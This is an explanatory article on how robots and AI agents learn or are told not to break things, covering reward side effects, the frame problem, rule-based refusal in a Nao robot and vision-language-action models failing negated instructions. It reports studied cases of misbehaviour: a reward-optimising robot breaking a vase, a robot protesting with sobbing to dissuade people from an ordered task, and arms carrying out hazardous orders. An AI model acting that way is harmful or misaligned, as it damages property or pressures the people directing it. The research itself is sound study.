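# How robots and other artificial agents learn not to break things, by training and by instruction

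## The prohibition, and the ways an agent can come to have it

A prohibition is a rule that an agent must not take a certain action or bring about a certain outcome. "Do not break things" is among the simplest prohibitions that people want machines to follow, and it applies both to a household robot near dishes and to a program with permission to delete files. An agent can get the rule by explicit instruction, when someone states it in words or code and expects the agent to apply it as stated. An agent can also have a learned prohibition, which is a disposition to avoid breakage that comes from examples, feedback or training rather than from an order at the time. Designers need one or the other because an agent given a task has, by default, no reason to leave everything else intact.

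### A vase in the way

The standard illustration comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the ways machine-learning systems cause accidents. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot learns by reinforcement, trying actions, receiving a score and shifting towards whatever scores higher. The score comes from a reward function, a formula that the designer writes. Training produces a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. If the reward function gives points only for moving the box, Amodei and colleagues expect that the robot will probably knock over the vase.

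This can happen even when the learning works correctly. The reward function has a term for the position of the box but none for the state of the vase, so two routes that differ only in what happens to the vase get the same score, which is all "indifferent" means here. If the route through the vase is even slightly quicker, it scores higher, however much damage it does. More training doesn't help, because the fault is in the objective. Amodei and colleagues put this among the failures that persist "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

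A broken vase is a side effect, a change the agent causes that is not part of its task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a real case in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. Its objective, a clean floor, was presumably what the owner wanted.

Taking points away for breaking the vase protects only the vase. Amodei and colleagues note that the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, adds scratched furniture and collisions with people. Somebody would have to think of each of these in advance and write it down, which the 2020 paper on side effects describes as infeasible at design time.

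### What does stay the same, and what should

Logicians had faced a similar list decades earlier. Amodei and colleagues remark in a footnote that their difficulty seems related to the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969 for programs that reason about actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a program with two rules. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the program cannot conclude that the object is still blue, because its rules don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The designer must add that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. These additions are called frame axioms, and a program with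 M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of them. For 100 actions and 200 properties, that is close to 20,000 axioms.

*Actions*, a set of lecture slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005), labels one such axiom "not breaking things". It states that an unbroken object stays unbroken when a robot drops something, provided that the robot dropped a different object or the unbroken one isn't fragile. The slides then give Ray Reiter's solution. For each property, the designer lists every action that can change it and assumes that the list is complete, so any other action leaves the property as it was. For "broken", the result is a single formula. After any action, an object is broken if and only if the robot just dropped it and it is fragile, a bomb just went off beside it, or it was already broken and the action didn't mend it. With such methods, the technical frame problem is, in the encyclopedia's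 phrase, "more-or-less solved".

This formula solves the frame problem by letting a robot predict what an action will leave unchanged, but it doesn't give the robot any preference about the outcome. The robot can predict with certainty that the vase will break and then break it. The designer of the box-carrying robot still has to convey what should stay the same.

Still, the logicians' default for facts, "nothing changes unless listed", suggests a similar default for conduct, "change nothing unless the task needs it", which might spare the designer from listing every vase. Amodei and colleagues consider several versions of this. The crudest penalises the distance between the room's present state and its initial state, so the robot would resist every change, including those that other people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have turned out if the robot had stood still,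 but standing still can do harm, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Another version penalises the robot's influence over its surroundings, but the robot might then destroy a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

All of these depend on how the designer describes the room. A spinning fan, for example, can be represented as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the same point against the frame problem's default assumption that most things stay the same. He invented a joke particle called the "fridgeon". Any particle in the universe is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's fridge is on, so switching the fridge on changes an astronomical number of things. The default therefore holds only for a sensible choice of what counts as a thing. Similarly, a general rule against side effects seems to shift the designer's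 work to choosing what counts as a change, rather than remove it.

### A price or a ban

A designer can write a rule against breaking a single vase in two ways. A penalty subtracts points from the robot's task score for breaking the vase. A hard constraint excludes every plan that breaks the vase, and the robot then compares the scores of the remaining plans.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points when the box arrives and loses 1 point for every second until then. Going straight takes 4 seconds and certainly breaks the vase. Squeezing past takes 5 seconds and breaks it one time in five. Going round the sofa takes 7 seconds and never breaks it. The average scores are these:

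| Route | No penalty | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 20 | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6 | 1 | −14 | ruled out |
| Squeezing past | 5 | 4 | 1 | ruled out |
| Round the sofa | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a penalty, the straight route scores best. With a penalty of 5, the gamble scores best, so the robot breaks a vase on about one trip in five instead of on every trip. The sofa route scores best only when the penalty exceeds 10, and a penalty set that way is right only for this room. If someone blocks the gap and the detour grows beyond 24 seconds, the straight route scores best again even at a penalty of 20.

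Under a hard constraint, the robot may not break the vase, however much time that would save. But if every route carries some risk, the robot never delivers the box. Almost any movement near a vase carries a little risk, so a workable constraint needs a number too, such as a maximum chance of breakage. Amodei and colleagues also suggest an option in between, a limited "budget" of impact that the agent may use as it likes.

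### Telling, teaching and doing both

*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) discusses how designers might give a machine rules of conduct, and sorts the strategies into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. It describes the field's aim in modest terms, as creating agents that "act as if they are moral agents".

In a top-down design, the designer starts with a specific ethical theory, works out what a computer would need in order to apply it, and builds the system accordingly. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) quotes this definition from a book by Wallach and Allen. One of Sharkey's examples is Ron Arkin's "ethical governor" for military robots, which checks every proposed action against stored laws of war and rules of engagement before allowing it. A similar system could store a list of fragile objects instead, but the criticism Sharkey reports would apply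 to it too. According to that criticism, many of the governor's stored rules are unclear and contradict each other, and commanders can override it when they judge the military need to be high enough.

A bottom-up design starts from behaviour. The agent explores, receives reward for conduct that people would praise, and discovers any principles along the way. Wallach (2007) traces the approach to evolutionary theory, developmental psychology and theories of learning, and counts even an engineer's fine-tuning of a system as a simple form of it. An agent can also learn from demonstrations, which are recorded performances of a task, or treat the undamaged state of the room it enters as a clue to how it should behave.

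In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested that instead of programming an adult mind, one might program a child's and educate it. He pictured the child's brain as a notebook with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. He didn't expect to get the "child machine" right the first time. The experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again, with the experimenter's judgement taking the place of natural selection. In teaching the machine, a punishment signal would make whatever came shortly before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal would make it more likely. Turing had taught one such machine a few things this way, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

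Turing also saw why punishment and reward are a slow way to teach. If they are the only channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of signals. A robot that learned about fragile things this way would get at most one yes or no per incident, and it would learn most about a prohibition from breakages. He therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels. Punishment and reward would teach the machine to obey orders in some symbolic language, and the rest of the teaching would come through those orders, which makes the method a hybrid in the vocabulary of 2005. In his example, the machine holds "Everything that teacher says is true", hears that teacher says "Do your homework now", and starts on the homework.

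Two of Turing's remarks bear on how far anyone could trust a machine that has been taught. He wrote that its teacher will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, and that learned processes never make the result completely certain, since "if they did they could not be unlearnt".

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, also arrive at a hybrid, by considering the evidence available to a learner. They count four kinds: explicit instructions, patterns in what other people do, the consequences of what they do, and approval or disapproval. Most of these provide little evidence of prohibitions. When people comply with a prohibition, there is typically nothing to see; for example, nobody at a dinner party notices that the guests aren't smashing the plates. People rarely praise someone for leaving something undone. Disapproval is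 informative, but it comes only after a violation, so it is less frequent in well-behaved societies, where one would want to train a robot. Letting the robot learn by trial and error among people is not acceptable, and a virtual world for it to practise in may be as hard to build as the norms themselves.

So they recommend giving the agent an initial set of legal, moral and social norms and letting it update them through instruction, observation and requests for advice. Their verdict covers the algorithms of 2019, but the point about invisible compliance applies whatever algorithm is used.

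### Eggs, parcels and other people's mugs

The rule "do not break things" is too strong, however an agent learns it. Cooks break eggs, and anyone who opens a parcel tears the packaging. A demolition crew's job is to destroy one building, but not the one next door. An owner may want her chipped mug smashed and thrown away.

A list of objects that the robot may break would not settle these cases. The robot may crack an egg over a pan but should not crush the same egg on the way home from the shop. With the mug, only the owner's consent separates the permitted act from the forbidden one, and a camera can't detect consent. Amodei and colleagues touch on this when they observe that if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it. They want their cleaning robot to throw out things that are unlikely to belong to anyone, such as stray candy wrappers, and to put aside things that might,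 such as stray cellphones. When consent or ownership is unclear, the robot could ask, but perhaps not very often.

Malle and colleagues build exceptions into their definition of a norm, which is an instruction to perform, or not to perform, action A in context C, where enough people in a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. When they asked people what one ought to do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people mentioned applied to only one context. These were prescriptions, and prohibitions on damage may well apply across more contexts. Norms also vary in strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and when two conflict, the agent should break the weaker one. One formal version scores each action in each context on a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). Cracking an egg would score near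 0 in a shop and near 1 when a recipe calls for it.

The frame problem arises here again in another form. Classical logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions, because a new premise never withdraws an old conclusion. The encyclopedia's example is the axiom that moving an object does not change its colour, which fails when someone moves the object into a pot of paint. "Do not break things, other things being equal" also has open-ended exceptions. Logicians have since built systems that can express such rules, but a designer must still supply the exceptions. A learner must instead infer them from cases, and any small set of cases fits many different rules.

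### Morality or safety

Sharkey objects to calling this sort of thing ethics. Her main example is a robot that Winfield and colleagues described in 2014 as "minimally ethical". It simulates the possible movements of itself and of other robots that stand in for people, and when one of those robots is heading for a hole, it blocks the way. When two were heading for the hole at once, it sometimes wavered between them because it had not been given a way to choose. Its makers thought it matched Asimov's first law of robotics well, which says that a robot may not let a human being come to harm. Sharkey considers it a safety mechanism that runs on preferences its programmers set, no more moral than an autopilot that lands a plane smoothly. She worries that people who hear that a machine is ethical may hand it decisions it cannot make, and forget that they remain responsible for what it does.

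She seems right about the vase, since steering around an object is collision avoidance. But by her own account, moral competence becomes necessary when a situation is ambiguous and requires understanding the people in it, as with the chipped mug. By her distinction, then, the core of "do not break things" is a matter of safety, but many of its exceptions require moral competence.

The work of Malle and colleagues supports a partial reply, that researchers can study a norm through the behaviour it produces. Their definition ties a norm to an action and a context, so an experimenter can vary the context, or the order given to the robot, and count what breaks without deciding whether the robot has a conscience. Their work doesn't take the reply much further, because an agent complies with a norm, in their sense, only if it knows that others follow the norm and demand it, and acts for that reason.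 Most of the learning methods they reviewed produce only behaviour that matches observed patterns or sanctions. An agent trained this way cannot express what it has learned or recognise that two norms conflict. Saying that an agent has learned a prohibition is therefore a claim about what it tends to do, and showing that it also represents the rule requires separate evidence.

### Five questions

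A robot that carries a box past a vase without incident might have learned the rule people wanted, or one of several worse rules that produce the same behavior in that room. Five questions help to tell these rules apart.

1. Does the rule reach things no lesson showed? A penalty for vases gives a robot no reason to spare the lamp.
2. Is it the right breadth? The robot that penalised every departure from the initial state would have spared the lamp too, and would also have tried to stop people from moving the chairs.
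3. Does it allow the right exceptions? The egg and the parcel test whether the agent can tell damage from the job itself, and the mug tests whether it takes account of whose things they are.
4. Does it hold when the task or an order pushes against it? The penalty of 5 gave way to a saving of two seconds. Orders are harder to judge, because a machine that accepts everything its teacher says has no ground for refusing to smash the vase, and yet if the teacher owns the vase it perhaps shouldn't refuse.
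5. Can anyone check what the agent learned? An engineer can read a constraint in code. With a trained policy the engineer is closer to the position of Turing's teacher, and has to rely on tests in whatever rooms somebody thought to set up.

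## Robots told in words what not to do

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University wrote constraints directly into their robots' code. Their paper *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015) describes a Nao, a small humanoid robot, that can refuse a spoken order and explain why. The robot has only a handful of rules, so a reader can follow every step from the order to the refusal.

### Five checks at the edge of a table

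An order to do X has to pass five checks. The robot must know how to do X, be physically capable of it, and be free to do it at that moment. Its social role must oblige it to obey the person speaking. Finally, doing X must not violate a norm.

Robots that decline orders had mostly done so for lack of knowledge or ability. For obligations and norms, Briggs and Scheutz wrote rules in formal logic. The central one is:

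obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

An agent adopts a goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and no permission to leave it undone. Obligations come from roles, so a supervisor's wish creates one, except for certain goals that only an administrator can order. An agent may leave a goal undone only if the goal is unsafe, meaning that it could harm some agent.

Strictly speaking, this rule only permits the robot to refuse. An article from the laboratory in The Conversation also words it as a permission, saying that the robot is "allowed to not perform" an action that could cause harm. But under the central rule, the robot takes on a goal only when it has no permission to refuse, so in practice it refuses any order that could cause harm, however unlikely or minor the harm.

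In the demonstration, the Nao stands near the edge of a table and a person tells it to walk forward. The program has no information about the edge, so it accepts the goal. The walking routine switches on the sonar, detects nothing to stand on and reports failure, and the robot replies that it cannot walk because "there is no support ahead". The person repeats the order. The program has now stored the fact that there is no support ahead. Under one of its rules, moving one metre in that situation may harm the robot unless an exception is on record, so the program classes the goal as unsafe and the robot answers, "But, it is unsafe." The person says, "I will catch you." The robot says "Okay", and at the next order it walks off the table.

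The promise evidently worked because it met an exception that Briggs and Scheutz had written into the rule by hand. The program could not judge whether the person was able to catch the robot or meant to. In their Scientific American article, *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (2017), they call the robot "credulous" and note that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall. The program can check who is speaking, and in another demonstration the robot refused an order because the speaker lacked the right role. But once someone has the role, the program accepts what that person says, much as Turing's machine does with its teacher.

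### What the rules leave out

The definition of "unsafe" covers only harm to agents. The robot is an agent, so it has grounds to stay on the table, but a vase is not, so the robot would have no grounds to refuse an order to walk into one. A programmer could extend the definition to objects with one line of code. It would take more work to write the necessary rules about which actions break which objects, since the program connects walking with harm only through the rule about missing support.

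Two examples in The Conversation show how much such rules would need to cover. In one, a distracted owner tells a household robot to run the garbage disposal while spoons and knives are stuck in it. In the other, a preschooler tells a daycare robot to throw a ball out of the window. The ball may land harmlessly in the yard or make a driver swerve, so the robot needs to know what is outside. It may also need to work out whether the child is only pretending to play catch. The laboratory said its programs were a long way from handling these cases.

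In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, a review of this research, Briggs, Williams and colleagues list unnecessary damage to property among the outcomes that could justify a refusal. In their example, a contractor asks a robot for one more plank, and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. They suggest that if he had asked for a plank from that fence, the robot could have taken the order as implying consent. This seems too generous unless the contractor had already asked the neighbour, and a rule about property would have to account for that too.

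Adding rules also becomes difficult when they conflict. In *The Moral Beauty of a Disobedient Robot*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Scheutz says that his group's approach to combining norms with uncertain sensor readings does not scale: "We can only handle a small number of conflicting norms." He adds that people have a large number of them.

The main argument for written rules is that a robot can cite them to explain its decisions. Briggs and colleagues argue that a system which learns proper conduct by watching people, without representing any principle, cannot justify what it decides. The Nao's second refusal follows from a rule that anyone can read. However, programmers also hand-wrote the function that turned the failed check into a sentence, so the robot could give explanations only for the cases they had prepared.

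### The red tower

A refusal prevents damage only if the person giving the order accepts it. Briggs and Scheutz tested this in an experiment they describe in Scientific American. Participants had to order a Nao robot to knock down three towers of aluminium cans wrapped in coloured paper. As each participant came in, the robot finished the red tower, raised its arms and said it had built the tower itself and was very proud of it.

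The robot carried out every order for one group, but for the other it objected when the participant chose the red tower. At the first order it said it had just built the tower, and at the second it said it had worked really hard on it. At the third it knelt, made a sobbing noise and said, "Please no!" At the fourth it walked over slowly and knocked the tower down.

Everyone in the first group ordered the robot to destroy the red tower. In the group that heard the protests, 12 of 23 participants left it standing. Most people in that group reported some discomfort at giving the order, but how much they felt made little difference to whether they spared the tower.

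Later versions of the experiment also found the effect. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) compared a humanoid robot with a non-humanoid one and found no significant difference in how people behaved. According to the later review by Briggs and colleagues, protest also worked as text on a screen, and when a different robot had built the tower. Across these studies, roughly a third to a half of the participants ended the task before the robot had made all its objections.

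A hidden experimenter controlled the robots, so none of this tests whether a robot can tell which things it should not break. The protest was arguably unwarranted, since knocking down towers was the task and the cans could be stacked again. A robot that objected to the wrong orders might well dissuade people just as often. The robot obeyed the fourth order, so the tower survived only when the person stopped asking before then.

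### Instructions with an exception in them

Newer robots often have no logical rules to consult, but similar rules can be written into a prompt. These work only if the words change what the model does. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of when robots should decline a task, includes a prompt instructing a model to abstain if an action is physically infeasible, needs a capability the robot lacks, or would create an avoidable safety risk.

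A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a worded instruction into robot movements, so the words have to affect the movements directly. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes one such model, π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. Its first part, a vision-language model already trained on pictures and text, breaks the images and instruction into small units called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, where information passes between tokens. A second part, the action expert, uses the result to produce a short sequence of movements, and the cycle repeats with new images. Engineers train the model on demonstrations, each paired with an instruction. The model has no separate list of forbidden actions for an engineer to read or extend.

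Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, tested whether such models can follow negated instructions, which give a task and exclude some way of doing it, such as a request for any tool except the knife. Their test set, NegaBench, has ten simulated scenarios in five categories. The table gives an example from each category and the success rates of π0.5 after training only on affirmative instructions, which name only what the robot should do.

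| What the instruction excludes | Example | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object | "place any food except the chips on the plate" | 91.59% | 3.50% |
| An attribute | "pick up the drink that is not red" | 88.00% | 0.50% |
| One item in a comparison | "pick the cup but not the nearest one" | 89.00% | 7.00% |
| A destination | "pick up the tomato but don't place it into the box" | 96.00% | 0.00% |
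| Several things at once | "a dumbbell, not the red one and not the biggest one" | 99.25% | 2.00% |
| Average | | 92.77% | 2.60% |

A trial counts as a success only if the robot finishes the task and respects every exclusion, so a robot that stands still fails. The affirmative instructions use the same scenes and skills as the negated ones, so clumsiness probably doesn't explain the gap. Two other VLAs also did badly on negated instructions, with GR00T succeeding on 1.05% and π0 on 15.40%.

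Li and colleagues then ran π0.5 on a real arm in five household scenarios. It succeeded in 229 of 250 trials with affirmative instructions (91.6%) and 31 of 250 with negated ones (12.4%). When told "Put a bowl into the microwave, except the stainless-steel bowl", it failed all 50 times. Picking one of the two bowls at random should have succeeded about half the time, so the exception apparently made the robot more likely to put the steel bowl in the microwave.

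### Why "except" did not work

One cause is that the demonstrations in the training data came with affirmative instructions, which mostly named the object the arm went on to handle. A model trained on them is likely to treat the mention of an object as a sign to reach for it, and has little chance to learn that "except" reverses this.

The effect of wording is especially clear in the diamond scenario. The arm succeeded in 22 of 25 trials when told to clear the table into the cabinet, "leaving the diamond on the table", but in only 1 of 50 when the instruction ended "except the diamond" instead. The two instructions mean the same thing, but only the first was used in the training demonstrations.

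The other part of the explanation is the route words take through the model. Li and colleagues gave the model pairs of instructions, one that satisfied the exclusion and one that asked for the excluded action, and measured how far apart the resulting movements were. When they blocked the action expert from drawing directly on the word tokens, the difference stayed near its full size in the deeper layers. When they blocked the image tokens from drawing on the words, it fell almost to zero. So the instruction mainly changes how the model represents the picture, and the action expert works from that representation. In the middle layers, the changes were concentrated on the objects the instruction was about. If "except the knife" highlights the knife in much the same way as "hand me the knife" does, the arm will reach for the knife.

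This may be only part of the mechanism. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes the route through the image from a direct one, in which an instruction triggers a familiar movement without the model properly locating the object. The diamond result would also fit that account, since the phrase from training may have triggered the movement learned with it.

A VLA can also do well without using its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model on images with the instructions hidden, and its success rate across 24 household tasks was 44.6%, against 47.8% for a model that received them. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the model could mostly infer the task from the image alone. Li and colleagues' arm did use its instructions, except for the word that excluded a bowl. It put the ceramic bowl in the microwave in 24 of 25 trials when told to, and the steel bowl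 in 25 of 25.

Li and colleagues also tested APT, a VLA whose training is meant to preserve the language ability of the original vision-language model. It succeeded on only 8.20% of negated instructions.

### Three remedies

An obvious remedy for a model that understands only positive orders is to rewrite negated orders as positive ones. Li and colleagues placed a second, small vision-language model in front of π0.5 to look at the scene and rewrite each instruction. It correctly turned "the drink that is not red" into "the green drink", but it turned "place any food except the chips on the plate" into "place any food on the plate" and returned one of the dumbbell orders unchanged. The success rate on negated orders rose to 55.70%, while the rate on affirmative orders fell to 71.58% because they went through the rewriter as well. A larger rewriter might do better, but it would add to the delay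 before each movement.

The second remedy was to also train π0.5 on 800 simulated demonstrations of negated instructions. This raised its success rate on these instructions to 88.60%, but took about 180 hours of training. For a real robot, somebody would have to record the demonstrations.

Li and colleagues' method, NegaAlign, does not need such demonstrations. For each negated instruction, they wrote at least one affirmative instruction that satisfies it and one that describes the excluded action. For example, they paired "Hand me a piece of tableware, but not the knife" with "Hand me the spoon" and "Hand me the knife". They froze the trained model and inserted small layers that learn to recognise a negated instruction and shift its internal representation towards that of the satisfying one. A frozen copy of the model processes the same camera image with the spoon instruction and with the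 knife instruction, and its representations of the image differ in the places where the choice matters. Training then pushes the new layers to make the image's representation under the negated instruction resemble the one under the spoon instruction in those places. Training does not involve the action expert.

| Remedy for π0.5 | Negated | Affirmative | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60% | 92.77% | – |
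| Rewriting the order | 55.70% | 71.58% | – |
| Training on negated demonstrations | 88.60% | 91.41% | 179.9 hours |
| NegaAlign | 88.45% | 92.51% | 4.6 hours |

When Li and colleagues left out the step that aligns the picture, the success rate on negated instructions was 21.35%, which supports their account of how the words affect the arm's movements. When they replaced the new layers with a version that altered every instruction, success on negated instructions stayed at 86.65%, but success on affirmative ones fell to 40.52%. The model therefore has to detect whether an instruction contains an exclusion before altering it.

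On the real arm, NegaAlign raised success on negated orders from 31 to 222 of 250 trials (88.8%). The arm obeyed the order about the bowls in 48 of 50 trials and left the diamond on the table in all 50. The order to hand over tableware but not the knife remained the hardest, at 37 of 50. Some of the 13 failures may have been unfinished tasks rather than handed-over knives, but this is still a poor score for an order not to hand over a knife.

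### How far this gets towards "do not break things"

Li and colleagues aimed to adapt a model to a given set of negated instructions, and they tested the real arm on the same five negated sentences they had used to train it. The arm followed those sentences reliably, but the trials don't show whether it has learned what "except" means in a new sentence.

The exclusions are also convenient because each rules out an object, a place or an arrangement, and can be restated as a positive instruction that the robot can already carry out. "Do not break anything" cannot be restated this way. It applies to every task, and complying with it depends on how the robot grips, moves and lets go as much as on what it picks up. The nearest case in the experiments is the order to put meat and vegetables on plates "without mixing them", which the arm followed in 40 of 50 trials, but even that could be restated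 as "on separate plates". Li and colleagues' stated success criterion would not penalize the robot for chipping the ceramic bowl on the way to the microwave. Other experiments directly measure whether VLAs damage things during ordinary tasks.

The arm also did not learn a standing rule against putting metal in microwaves. When someone asked for the steel bowl, the adapted arm put it in the microwave in 23 of 25 trials. Li and colleagues count this in the method's favour, because it shows that the arm had not just learned to avoid the steel bowl. They are right as far as following instructions is concerned, but the result also means that the prohibition lasts only as long as the order that contains it, and that the next person can reverse it by asking. The Nao at the table edge, by contrast, had a rule that applied no matter who gave the order.

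Even so, the experiments show that π0.5 had to be trained to obey a stated prohibition. Without further training it failed almost every time, although it had the skill and had been told the prohibition. *HazardArena* (2026) reports a similar result for orders that a robot should refuse. After training on safe tasks only, a real arm running π0 completed 46.0% of safe orders and 39.6% of matched hazardous ones, so it carried out the hazardous orders nearly as often as its skill allowed. After the researchers added examples of refusal to the training, it completed 47.4% of the safe orders and 0.4% of the hazardous ones. They caution that a low rate of hazardous outcomes is not by itself evidence of refusal, because in longer tasks the arm sometimes began the dangerous procedure and failed because of a bad grasp.

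A robot can also break things while obeying a prohibition. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) considers a robot holding a wine bottle that it must not place on a rack. Dropping the bottle would comply with the prohibition but could break it, so the paper's method steers the robot to keep holding the bottle.

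## How people infer a prohibition from a few examples

Children rarely hear the full rule against breaking things stated. A parent shouts "Don't!" when a cup hits the floor, and again over a plate and a toy train, and then expects the child not to break the neighbours' lamps either. Most children manage this, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about how, largely over what a learner must already have for a few examples to be enough.

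### Rules that fit the same scoldings

Suppose a father has scolded his daughter four times, each time for breaking something of the family's while he was in the room. She could take the rule to be "do not break things", "do not break this family's things" or "do not be seen breaking things". All three fit the four scoldings equally well, and would fit more scoldings of the same kind. The rules differ only in cases that haven't come up yet, such as breaking a friend's toy or breaking something when no one else is in the room.

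Ludwig Wittgenstein described this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil who has been taught to write out the even numbers does so correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way. He may have understood the instruction as "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4", and every example he had seen fits that reading.

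Saul Kripke took the point further in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) with an invented operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both plus and quus, and Kripke's imagined sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which one they meant. A theory of learning needs only the weaker claim that the same examples can fit more than one rule. Even if the father knows exactly which rule he means, his daughter can't tell from his four scoldings alone, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

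### Are the lessons too poor?

Moral nativists, among them John Mikhail and Susan Dwyer, hold that children are born with part of the rule system. They adapt Noam Chomsky's poverty of the stimulus argument about grammar. Children come to draw distinctions that nobody taught them, they argue, so the distinctions must come from the children themselves.

*Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) sets out the evidence for this argument before answering it. People distinguish reasonable from unreasonable risks, and intended harm from harm that is merely foreseen. Parents seldom explain these distinctions. Research on conversations between parents and young children found little explicit moral instruction, and most of it was "no!" or "don't!". Yet children as young as three have a subtle grasp of rules, sometimes after a single episode. They also get almost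 no negative evidence, meaning that hardly anyone tells them where a rule stops applying.

An important distinction for breakages is between act-based and outcome-based rules. "Do not break it" is act-based, because it concerns what the agent does, while "Do not let it be broken" is outcome-based. A girl who watches a vase slide off a shelf and doesn't reach for it violates only the second rule. Many familiar rules are act-based. For instance, the rule against stealing doesn't oblige people to stop every theft.

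The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks children can learn such distinctions from the lessons they get. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argued that a statistical principle known from research on word learning could explain how. Nichols's *Rational Rules* (2021) extended the account to several other features of moral rules.

### Counting the cases a rule covers

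May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the size principle with dice. A friend on the phone has dice with anything from 6 to 10 sides. She picks one at random, rolls it 12 times, and never gets more than 5. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but a ten-sided die would probably have shown a higher number by then. The six-sided die is about 460 times as likely as the ten-sided one to produce that exact series of rolls, but only about 6 times as likely as a seven-sided one.

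A rule resembles a die in that it covers a certain number of cases. If the examples come at random from the cases a rule covers, then the probability of any particular n examples under rule h is

p(examples | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

as long as the rule covers them all, and zero if it doesn't. The learner multiplies this likelihood by how plausible the rule seemed beforehand (its prior probability) and compares the results across the rules she is considering.

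Suppose a house has four kinds of breakable things: cups, plates, lamps and windows. An act-based rule covers four kinds of case, because it covers only breaking them. An outcome-based rule covers eight, because it also covers letting them break. The daughter starts with no preference between the two rules, and she is scolded only for things she broke herself.

| Scoldings | Likelihood, act-based | Likelihood, outcome-based | Odds for act-based | Probability of act-based |
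|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1/512 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 4 | 1/256 | 1/4,096 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The girl can learn that letting a plate fall is allowed without anyone telling her, which is the reply to the nativists. If the rule also prohibited letting things fall, about half of the scoldings should have been for that, so their absence is evidence that it doesn't. She can also change her mind quickly, because a single scolding for letting a lamp fall has probability zero under the act-based rule and leaves only the outcome-based rule.

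The variety of the examples also matters. If all four scoldings were about cups, "do not break cups" would be favored by 256 to 1 over the act-based rule about all four kinds of thing, because it covers only one kind of case. A single scolding about a plate would rule out the cups-only rule. Language learners seem to need variety as well. Endress and Ahmed (2022) point out that people learn a grammatical rule, such as adding "-ed" for the past tense, only if it occurs with many different words. Hearing a few words very often is not enough.

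### Acts and outcomes in experiments

A blog post, *Learning social rules* (2016), describes how Nichols and colleagues tested their account. Participants saw examples of people violating a rule and then judged new cases. If every example showed an action that caused a certain outcome, participants also counted other actions with other outcomes as violations, but they didn't count failing to prevent the original outcome. They extended the rule to omissions only if the examples included omissions.

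The size principle predicts this pattern, but people come to prefer act-based rules after fewer examples than it predicts. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the 2016 experiments inferred an act-based rule from a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused the outcome. In the table above, one example gives odds of only 2 to 1. Unless people think that outcome-based rules cover far more cases than the table assumes, they must have favoured act-based rules before they saw any example. A nativist would explain this preference as an inborn bias.

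Ayars and Nichols offer another explanation, that people have learned what rules are usually like. They take the idea of an "overhypothesis" from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each will expect the same of the next bag, so if she draws one red marble from it, she will conclude that the rest are red. Similarly, people who have met mostly act-based rules may expect the next one to be act-based.

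Three studies tested whether people can learn such expectations. In the first, participants learned either three act-based rules or three outcome-based rules (which Ayars and Nichols call "consequence-based") and then a new rule. Those who had learned the outcome-based rules were more likely to think the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. In the second, learning three outcome-based rules had a stronger effect than learning one. In the third, participants read about either laws that people can violate by accident or laws that they can violate only by acting, and then learned a new rule. Those who had read about the accident laws were more likely to think the new rule covered accidents.

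A simple model gives the same pattern as the first two studies. Suppose a learner starts with no idea what share of rules is act-based. After she learns three outcome-based rules and no others, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 4/5 chance that the next one is outcome-based. After only one such rule, it gives 2/3. She then sees an example that fits both kinds of rule but is twice as likely under an act-based one. Her probability that the new rule is outcome-based is now 67% if she had learned three outcome-based rules, 50% if she had learned one, and 11% if she had learned three act-based rules instead.

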